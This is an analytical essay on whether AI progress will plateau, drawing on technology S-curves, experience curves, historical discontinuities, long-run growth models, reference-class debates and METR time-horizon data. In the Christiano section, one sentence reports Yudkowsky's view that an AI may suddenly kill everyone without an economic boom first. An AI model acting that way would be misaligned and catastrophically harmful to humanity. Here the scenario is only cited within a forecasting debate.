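In the first of two 1992 papers on disk drives, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School studied components such as the heads that read and write data. Each component's performance followed an S-curve, but the curve flattened at different levels in different companies. Some companies got far more out of an old component than competitors that had given up on it. Christensen concluded that engineers may stop making progress because they have forecast that a technology is mature. A plateau of that kind is very weak evidence of a technology's ceiling, because it reflects what people believed about the technology.

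His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), dealt with architecture, or how the components fit together. Newcomers had an advantage over established firms in architecture, though not in components. Christensen thought a sequence of crossing S-curves was the wrong way to picture such changes, because a new architecture often sold first to customers with different needs. Smaller drives, for instance, held less data than large ones but fitted into smaller computers.

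Disk drives as a whole kept improving while their components levelled off. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article about the cost of reading DNA, reports that the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk doubled roughly every year for decades. It explains such trends, including the growth in transistors per chip, as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation. These examples support Kurzweil's claim that a succession of technologies can sustain a trend, but they come from computing, and the succession ended for crewed aircraft.

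The evidence suggests that any one AI design, such as the present kind of language model, will level off at some point. But if "AI" means every machine that people will ever build to do intellectual work, a plateau in one design may hardly show in AI's overall progress.

### Why costs can fall while records stand still

Economists who study technology more often plot cost than performance, and their graphs tend to look much smoother. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, forecasters fit three main types of curve: S-curves, exponentials and *experience curves*, which relate a product's cost to the total number that manufacturers have made. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, discovered the last of these in 1936 while studying the cost of aeroplanes. *Wright's law* is

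C = C₁ x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w determines how fast people learn to make the thing more cheaply. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling makes the product 20 per cent cheaper.

The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the quantity produced. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas, including these two, on the costs of 62 technologies, mostly in energy, chemicals and information technology. They used *hindcasting*, which meant fitting each formula to the earlier data and checking its forecasts against the later data. Wright's law did best, though only slightly better than Moore's.

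Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to separate because production tends to grow exponentially. If production x grows as exp(gt), Wright's law gives a cost that falls as exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two methods were highly correlated. Its data include some low-technology products, such as milk, which became about 2 per cent cheaper a year over 78 years and ended at around a fifth of its initial cost.

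Neither law contains a ceiling, yet both forecast these costs fairly well. This is compatible with Heninger's plateaus, partly because cost can keep falling while performance stays flat. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions that the cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law closely. Ford kept the car's basic design for almost twenty years, and the price fell from about $850 to under $300 while the top speed barely changed. Costs also fall more smoothly because they combine hundreds of small savings in factories, whereas a speed record depends on a few teams and one extreme machine.

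Whether a technology seems to plateau also depends on whether its cost is plotted against time or cumulative production. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost per unit by 20 per cent, a version of Wright's law. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative production doubles in the second year and the cost falls by a fifth. The next such fall takes two more years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. The cost still follows Wright's law exactly, but it seems to level off when plotted against time because sales have stopped growing.

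Costs can fall only so far. The coal study found that power plants became cheaper to build until about 1970, then more expensive until about 1990, while the price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. Because a plant has to burn coal, the price of coal limits how cheap its electricity can become, however good the plant is. The database of 62 technologies may also overstate how much costs usually fall, because people seldom keep long production records for products that failed.

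The importance of an AI plateau may therefore depend on whether capability or cost stops improving. If the best systems stopped getting more capable while they were still too expensive to meet Karnofsky's test about jobs, falling costs alone could make them transformative some years later.

### Measuring a jump

Sudden leaps are the subject of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. The researchers measured each leap by how many years early it came:

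jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last data point.

In the researchers' example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine now raises it to 800. That gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. When earlier progress was exponential, the researchers did the same calculation with logarithms. They called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years, and *robust* if it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

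The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, cut the time it took to send a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Until then messages had to go by ship, which took more than a week, and ships had been getting faster only slowly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump applied only to shorter messages.

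The first nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives by weight as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The figure of 7,000 years assumes that earlier progress was exponential. If it was linear, the jump was equal to about three million years of progress. The jump was huge under either assumption, but its length in years depends as much on how slowly earlier explosives improved as on the power of the bomb.

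The method can also miss very fast progress. By this measure, light intensity made only one jump, of about 1,000 years, with the argon flash of 1943, a lamp powered by high explosive that the Manhattan Project used to photograph its experiments. For later years, the researchers used steeper trends as their baseline, and lasers never got ten years ahead of them. Laser progress therefore counts as continuous, even though the record doubled about twice a year, which is sudden in the sense used earlier.

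In AI, the best chess programs never made a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest set off the present boom, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. AlexNet still changed the direction of the whole field, so progress that looks smooth on an engineer's graph can cause upheaval for everyone else.

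### How common jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

| What the researchers found | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with a jump of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a jump of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Trends with a jump that was both large and robust | 12 |
| Events that caused the large, robust jumps | 10 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one large and robust jump. Such jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. They occurred about once per thousand years of data, which, taken at face value, implies a 2 per cent chance of such a jump in a given measure over any twenty-year period.

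Both figures need caution because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards them and treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The group had collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and had not finished investigating about fifty of them.

The rate per year, by contrast, probably understates how often jumps happen in a century with modern engineering and budgets. Many of the years in the data belong to antiquity and the Middle Ages, but nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987. The exception is the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC. However, modern records are also better, which makes recent jumps easier to find.

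AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship. It found none in 6 trends in product performance, which is closer to what people want a product for, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. The samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a determined person with enough money can sometimes buy a jump in a feature. For example, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but Grace reports that its holds were never full and that it ran at a loss for years.

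Other jumps occur when steady progress crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean, so it did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft kept getting faster, and in 1919 one crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the best liner. This counts as a jump of 351 years in how fast an army could deliver a weapon across the Atlantic, although aircraft had improved gradually. Grace makes a similar argument about intercontinental missiles and thinks someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

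An AI system that can do nine-tenths of a job might be like an aircraft that can fly nine-tenths of the way across an ocean. It would replace few workers until it could do the rest, and then perhaps a great many at once.

A jump may also signal faster progress to come. AI Impacts found that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI progress would more often be followed by a steeper trend than by a return to the old one.

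### Guessing the ceiling in advance

Progress in superconductors has included both a jump and a plateau. A superconductor conducts electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1957 physicists produced a theory of why this happens, which later won a Nobel Prize, and they took it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvins. In 1987 a ceramic compound superconducted at over 90 kelvins, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvins, about four times the supposed limit.

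A forecast based on the new trend would then have been wrong in the other direction, predicting too much progress. AI Impacts puts progress after the jump at 5.7 kelvins a year. At that rate, going from 125 kelvins to room temperature would have taken about thirty years. Instead, progress plateaued for 27 years from 1988.

Extrapolation would have failed even more badly for ships. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships followed a curve close to singular growth, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, instead of about 400. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. The longest plateau came after the pyramids. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand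 years later.

None of these people could have predicted the ceiling from a graph of progress up to that point. Going by the record of other technologies, AI will probably plateau, quite possibly several times with restarts in between. A jump at some stage would be unusual but far from unheard of. The record doesn't show whether the first long plateau will come below or above the transformative threshold.

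## Which past cases AI should be compared with

To forecast AI progress from the history of technology, forecasters have to choose which technologies to compare it with. They call the chosen set of past cases a *reference class*. Every new case belongs to many reference classes, which usually give different answers. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers, marathon runners and 60-year-old women die at different rates, and there may be too few people who fit all three descriptions to estimate a rate for them.

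Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Many think it refutes the theory that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the rival theories have versions of the same problem. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes a large number of predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. AI is an individual case, so the choice of class has to rest on an argument about which similarities matter.

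### Four classes

| Class | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transport machines | Speed rose for decades, then levelled off | A plateau, probably where further progress stops being worth its price |
| Computing hardware | Performance grew exponentially for more than half a century | Decades more of rapid progress |
| General-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity | They spread slowly and changed most industries | Deep change over several decades, even if performance levels off |
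| Long-run world growth | Growth sped up more than once | Another acceleration, perhaps a very large one |

Aircraft and cars resemble AI in that each improvement tends to take more resources than the last. Drag has this effect on vehicles. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) notes a similar pattern in chess programs, which need exponentially more computing power for a linear rise in Elo rating. The best reason to reject the comparison is that a better AI system might help design the next one, whereas a faster aircraft doesn't help design its successor.

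Computing hardware is an obvious comparison because AI runs on it. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* uses Moore's law, among other cases, to argue that people should expect at least exponential growth from technology in general. Chips also kept improving even though they got steadily harder to make. Yudkowsky points out that Intel had to increase its spending exponentially, but computing power doubled faster than the spending did. However, the number of transistors on a chip measures an input to AI, not what AI can do, and the chess programs show how much the two can differ. Chips are also famous for not levelling off, so they are as unrepresentative as aircraft.

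Economists call a technology *general-purpose* when many industries adopt it and build on it. AI seems to qualify, since people already use it for writing, programming, science and much else. Such technologies have usually taken a long time to matter. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before steam railways carried passengers. Thomas Edison opened power stations in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until around 1920. The weakness of this class is that people call a technology general-purpose only once it has changed many industries, which leaves out the ones that looked promising and then disappointed. Putting AI in the class therefore assumes that it will have wide effects.

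Of the four cases, only world growth includes changes large enough to meet the transformative threshold. It also requires the least theory. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes an argument from ignorance: if we don't trust any detailed explanation of why growth sped up in the past, we should give some probability to it speeding up again. The main objection is that there were few accelerations and the data on the early ones are poor.

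### Two readings of long-run growth

Economists disagree about whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made the case for a smooth rise with a simple model:

1. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. So technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
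2. For most of history, better technology fed more people and left each of them about as poor as before. So population grew in step with technology.
3. Population p therefore grew at a percentage rate proportional to p itself, or dp/dt = kp².

The solution to that equation is the singular curve described earlier. Kremer's figures follow it roughly for a very long time.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
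|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |

Kremer also found that, among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. But the pattern of larger populations growing faster broke down in the 1960s, and the population growth rate has since halved. In Kremer's fuller model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so extra output no longer leads to more inventors. Those who expect AI to restart the acceleration think extra output would again lead to more invention, because it could buy computers that do an inventor's work.

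In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) instead fitted two million years of estimated world output with three successive periods of steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Becomes the larger part of the economy in |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
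| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The last row looks odd because industry takes over from farming very gradually in Hanson's model, so the economy is still approaching the 6.3-year doubling time.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Counting a still earlier mode in which animal brains grew, each had cut the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by those factors gives an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The abstract of a later version says more cautiously that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within a century.

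The dates are much less precise. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming mode, the next one would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to pre-1900 data. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A version with four modes, which he liked less, predicted 35-fold.

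The model he preferred also did badly on a newer test. It predicted that output would be doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020, when industry was to become the larger part of the economy. By David Roodman's figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the last doubling before then took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman returned to the smooth curve and added random shocks to it. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, his model reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't believe this will happen. He reports that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model can easily explain, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. The first finding supports Hanson's steps, while the second supports neither the steps nor the smooth curve. People can therefore agree that AI should be compared with world growth and still draw different forecasts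 from it.

Hanson also forecast a plateau, but only after the economy had grown about a million times larger. He reasoned that even if output doubled only every two years, twenty doublings would take forty years, and he thought growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Psychologists distinguish between forecasting from how similar cases turned out (the *outside view*) and forecasting from the details of the case at hand (the *inside view*). In the experiments that made the distinction famous, the outside view was usually more accurate. Japanese students, for example, expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had usually finished such work, the students correctly answered one day before the deadline.

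Hanson wanted to forecast AI in the same way. In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky reprints at length, he argued that people are biased towards inside views and forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. In another post he added that new theories are "way too easy" to generate, so people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to the distant future.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs many near-identical cases and that AI has none. He said people offer analogies instead, which they tend to choose after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied within hours that many comparisons are useful even when the cases are less alike. He suggested looking at past occasions when somebody had predicted an event and claimed that nothing else was like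 it, and he presumably did not expect those predictions to have a good record.

Yudkowsky (2010) made the objection more fully in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he called the problem "reference class tennis". One writer had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with the arrival of farming and industry, and so expected much faster growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design, and conclude that moderate forecasts would look absurdly timid. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had matched their favourite precedent. He argued that the students' essays were different because each new essay was much like the hundreds that researchers had already studied.

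Hanson answered in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection and had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments for years. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well people have tested the concepts they use. He thought Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "self-improving", had not been tested enough.

Yudkowsky's alternative was to reason about causes and draw only rough conclusions. His example in *The Weak Inside View* (2008) was Moore's law. Human engineers produced that trend, so it measures how fast chips improve when their designers think at human speed. If the designers thought a million times faster, progress should speed up, though he would not say by how much, and he allowed that it might then hit physical limits and stop permanently. A commenter objected that chip designers had relied more and more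 on computers for decades and had needed all that help just to keep the old pace. Hanson apparently also replied there, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth modes would not continue.

Yudkowsky is right that people pick reference classes to suit their conclusions, and his objection applies fully to the choice of aircraft. But picking a causal story to suit a conclusion is about as easy, and a story has no track record that others can check. His strongest example also assumes that AI systems already do the engineering, so it doesn't help judge whether progress will stop before they can.

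### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares AI with ordinary industries. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, an essay on whether growth has accelerated smoothly, he argued that people in nearly every industry learn by doing and improve on what they inherit, so productivity rises fairly continuously for decades. He gave farming, batteries, semiconductors and AI as examples. Another participant thought that most industries rise quickly, level off and often decline. The evidence in the last section partly supports both views, since costs have tended to fall steadily while performance records have come in bursts.

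Christiano made his expectation testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

AI Impacts checked whether past growth passed the same test, in which each doubling must follow one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. That exception depends on very rough guesses about ancient populations. The industrial revolution looks gradual by this standard, at least in Kremer's population figures, which doubled in the 600 years to 1600, again in the 200 years after 1650, and again in the century after 1850.

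Yudkowsky replies that world output may be the wrong thing to watch. He expects it to grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, with no boom beforehand. Christiano answers that investors would already have made money from weaker versions of the same AI, and that this would have shown up as faster growth. Yudkowsky doubts that investors are so far-sighted. Neither view depends on whether AI levels off later.

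### What the weights do

A natural compromise is to use several classes and give each a weight. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that technologies like aircraft pass the transformative threshold 10 per cent of the time and technologies like computing 70 per cent of the time. If w is the weight on the aircraft class, the chance that AI passes is

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 70%.

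No data set contains the right weights for aircraft and computing, and the choice of weights changes the answer considerably. Giving aircraft 60 per cent of the weight and computing 40 per cent produces an answer of 34 per cent, while weights of 30 and 70 produce 52 per cent. Each ten points of weight moved from aircraft to computing raises the answer by six percentage points.

The exercise can still help two people see where they disagree. If they both accept the 10 and the 70, they can stop arguing about whether aircraft levelled off and discuss whether AI is more like an aircraft or a computer. They would also find it hard to agree on the percentages, since it isn't clear that the car was transformative.

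### Alexander's default

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander proposes a rule for people who have no suitable reference class and no theory of the process behind a trend. He argues that they should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, and calls this Lindy's law. If you pass a geyser and read on a sign that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. But if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, that seems very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long wait.

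Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that we are equally likely to be looking at any point in the trend's life. Call its age so far t. It will last at least s more years only if the part already behind us is at most t/(t + s) of the whole. Since every fraction is equally likely, the probability of that is also t/(t + s). With t = 7 and s = 2, the trend survives with probability 7/9 and stops with probability

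1 − 7/9 = 22%.

The trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years, because 7/(7 + 7) is a half, so seven years is the median. Alexander also says that a trend lasts that long "on average", which is wrong if he means the arithmetic mean. The mean is infinite because very long runs are too likely: the formula gives a 7 per cent chance of another 93 years and a 0.7 per cent chance of another 993. A related distribution has a mean of seven more years, but its median is only 2.9 years and its chance of the trend stopping within two years is 40 per cent.

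The result also depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name (1956) | 70 years | 3% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 years | 12.5% |
| The start of large-scale language models (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (2024) | 1.7 years | 54% |

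Alexander admits that people choose 2019 as the start date "sort of arbitrarily". Each start date defines a different trend, so choosing one raises the reference class problem again. A trend can also end without reaching a plateau. Alexander says the rule predicts when a trend will change shape, and AI progress could change shape by speeding up.

He uses Lindy's law to challenge sceptics who say that AI will never reach some alarming level of ability. He asks those who claim to understand what drives AI progress for their model, with figures for things like data-centre growth and algorithmic improvement. He asks the others why they don't accept Lindy's law. He also lists forecasters who announced plateaus too early.

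A sceptic could answer that the moment of observation isn't random. Most people notice a fad near its peak, and if they all applied the rule then, most would overestimate how long it will last. The same may be true of a technology that everybody has started writing about.

A sceptic could also base a forecast on the record of other technologies, instead of on a model or total ignorance. In Heninger's data, progress continued for 20 years on average before it stopped. If AI progress has the same average and is equally likely to stop in any year, the chance of a stop within two years is about 10 per cent, less than half of Alexander's figure. The chance within 20 years is 63 per cent, compared with 74 per cent under Lindy's law. So the record doesn't support expecting a plateau very soon, but by either method a plateau within 20 years is more likely than not.

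The best reply is that nobody is as ignorant about AI as the rule requires. We don't give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, because we know roughly how long people live. Alexander limits the rule to "true ignorance", and he reports that the forecasters who study AI most closely expect companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for only another few years. A sceptic who points out that spending can't keep multiplying has a reason to expect slower progress after that, even without a complete model. Someone who thinks AI systems will soon do most AI research has a reason to expect faster progress, but should explain how in just as much detail.

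## Forecasts of a plateau tested against AI's record

If AI is going to level off, measurements of its progress so far might be expected to show some sign of it. But S-curves give very little warning. Let E be the value that an exponential trend would have reached by a given date, and K the ceiling. A logistic curve that started far below its ceiling and grew at the same early pace would be at

E / (1 + E/K).

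| The exponential has reached | The logistic curve is lower by |
|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 1% |
| 10% of the ceiling | 9% |
| 50% of the ceiling | 33% |
| 100% of the ceiling | 50% |
| 200% of the ceiling | 67% |

If ability doubles every four months, an exponential curve rises from a tenth of the ceiling to the ceiling in 13 months. Before it reaches that tenth, distinguishing it from a curve that levels off at the ceiling would require very precise measurement.

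AI measurements are not precise enough to detect a 9 per cent shortfall from an exponential trend. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, tests AI systems and estimates each one's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729. If the model had fallen 9 per cent short of the trend, the trend value would have been 352 minutes. If it had fallen short by half, the trend value would have been 640 minutes, which is still within the margin. Testing several models helps only partly, because METR gives them mostly the same tasks, so an unrepresentative task distorts all the results.

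### Plateaus that forecasters expected too early

Forecasters who know that a ceiling must exist often place it just beyond the latest data. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives solar power as one of two examples from outside AI. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* showed solar installations levelling off, but they kept growing. The International Energy Agency (which Alexander calls the "World Energy Organization") publishes these figures as scenarios of where a set of policies would lead, so they are not quite failed predictions.

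His other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly projected that the fall would slow down, but it didn't. Alexander thinks the fall may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but it continues in Colombia and Chile. These errors also affect the population forecasts mentioned earlier, because world population will level off sooner and at a smaller size if birth rates fall further than the UN expects.

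Alexander chose these cases because the plateau came later than forecast. Stine's curve of vehicle speeds was wrong in the opposite direction, and nobody has counted which mistake is more common. The forecasters in both of Alexander's cases were right that growth or decline must eventually stop, but they had no good estimate of where.

### METR's time horizon

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a problem with ordinary tests of AI. Models master each new test so quickly that researchers have to replace it, and scores on the replacement can't be compared with scores on the old test. METR designed its measure to avoid this problem by putting tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, based on how long each task takes a person.

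The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. They ranged from 66 small steps in software work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to research engineering problems that take an expert about 8 hours. METR ran each model on the tasks and fitted the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A horizon of five hours does not mean that the model works for five hours, since it may finish in minutes. It means that the model has an even chance on tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

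METR re-estimated many of the horizons in January 2026 with a larger suite of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | Horizon, old tasks (minutes) | Horizon, new tasks (minutes) | Margin of error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
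| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

From 2019 to 2025 METR's time horizon for the best models doubled about every 196 days. On the new tasks it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The acceleration was weaker on the old tasks, with doubling times of 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with a single logistic curve for the whole period, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start.

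The latest values are also the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the margin of error as 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the margin is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest in the suite. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

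Estimates also change after publication. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026 METR's data file listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases, which would leave gaps in the series.

### One S-curve

The best-known attempt to find a plateau in METR's data is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper dated 5 February 2026 by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. It fits two statistical models to METR's old-task estimates for 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The two fits should be judged separately.

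The simpler model is a single logistic curve. Its estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, so growth in minutes per year would already have peaked. METR had also considered such a curve but placed the inflection point far in the future.

The curve would level off at roughly twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models released on either side of June 2025 were o3, at 94 minutes on the old tasks, and Grok 4, at 109. GPT-5 followed in August at 138. A smooth curve through these points reaches about 105 minutes in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

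A week before the date on the paper, METR had already published an estimate above that level, 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, but the margin of error was so wide that this alone proved little. METR then put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and, in May, another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. For a fair comparison, the curve's ceiling should be higher on the new tasks. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent when METR changed the suite, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about 5.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that, though the bottom of its margin of error is about level with the ceiling. The estimate for Mythos is about three times the ceiling or more. Alexander ranks the paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", which seems fair for this curve.

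The curve fit so well, despite failing so quickly, because of how the researchers measured the fit. They subtracted the curve's value from each model's actual horizon, squared the difference and averaged the results, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fitting tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Horizons in minutes |
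| Two S-curves multiplied | 204 | 14 minutes | Success rates on the tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of the horizons |
| Two exponentials multiplied | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Success rates on the tasks |

Squaring the errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models. A single S-curve with the ceiling and inflection point above would put GPT-4 at between 10 and 20 seconds in March 2023, about a twentieth of METR's estimate of 5.4 minutes. That five-minute miss adds only about 27 to the sum of squared errors. A 10 per cent miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would add about 300.

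METR fits logarithms, so a twofold error counts equally at any length. Both choices have some merit. A ceiling affects the top of a curve most, so someone looking for one has reason to concentrate on recent models. But then half a dozen points from a single year determine the result, and the six years of growth before them hardly count.

The single S-curve was also the only curve fitted to the quantity used to score the curves in the table. Two exponentials multiplied can match METR's single exponential exactly if the second is constant, so their much worse score must come from how they were fitted, not from the shape of the curve. Ge and his colleagues write that comparing the errors is "not fair" for this reason. They also note that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

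### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The paper's other model is more interesting. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two parts. One is base ability, which comes from larger models and more data. The other is reasoning, which comes from training a model to work through a problem before it answers. In symbols,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview. It puts the inflection point of reasoning at 6 June 2026.

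This could explain why progress has looked exponential for so long. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so when one factor levels off, another that has just begun to grow can make up for it. The paper proves a version of this for any number of identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With five curves, growth begins at five times the rate of a single curve, loses about one fifth of that initial rate each time a curve levels off, and stops after the last.

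In that simplified version, percentage growth can only slow down, which does not match the acceleration METR found. The fitted model allows growth to accelerate because the "1 +" in the formula means that reasoning has no effect until reasoning models exist, and then it speeds growth up.

The two-part model is also harder to refute than the single curve, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If METR's 196-day trend had continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by then. Opus 4.6 and Mythos were both well above that earlier in the year, so both the two-part model and the exponential it was meant to correct were too pessimistic. These results don't show whether progress slowed after June.

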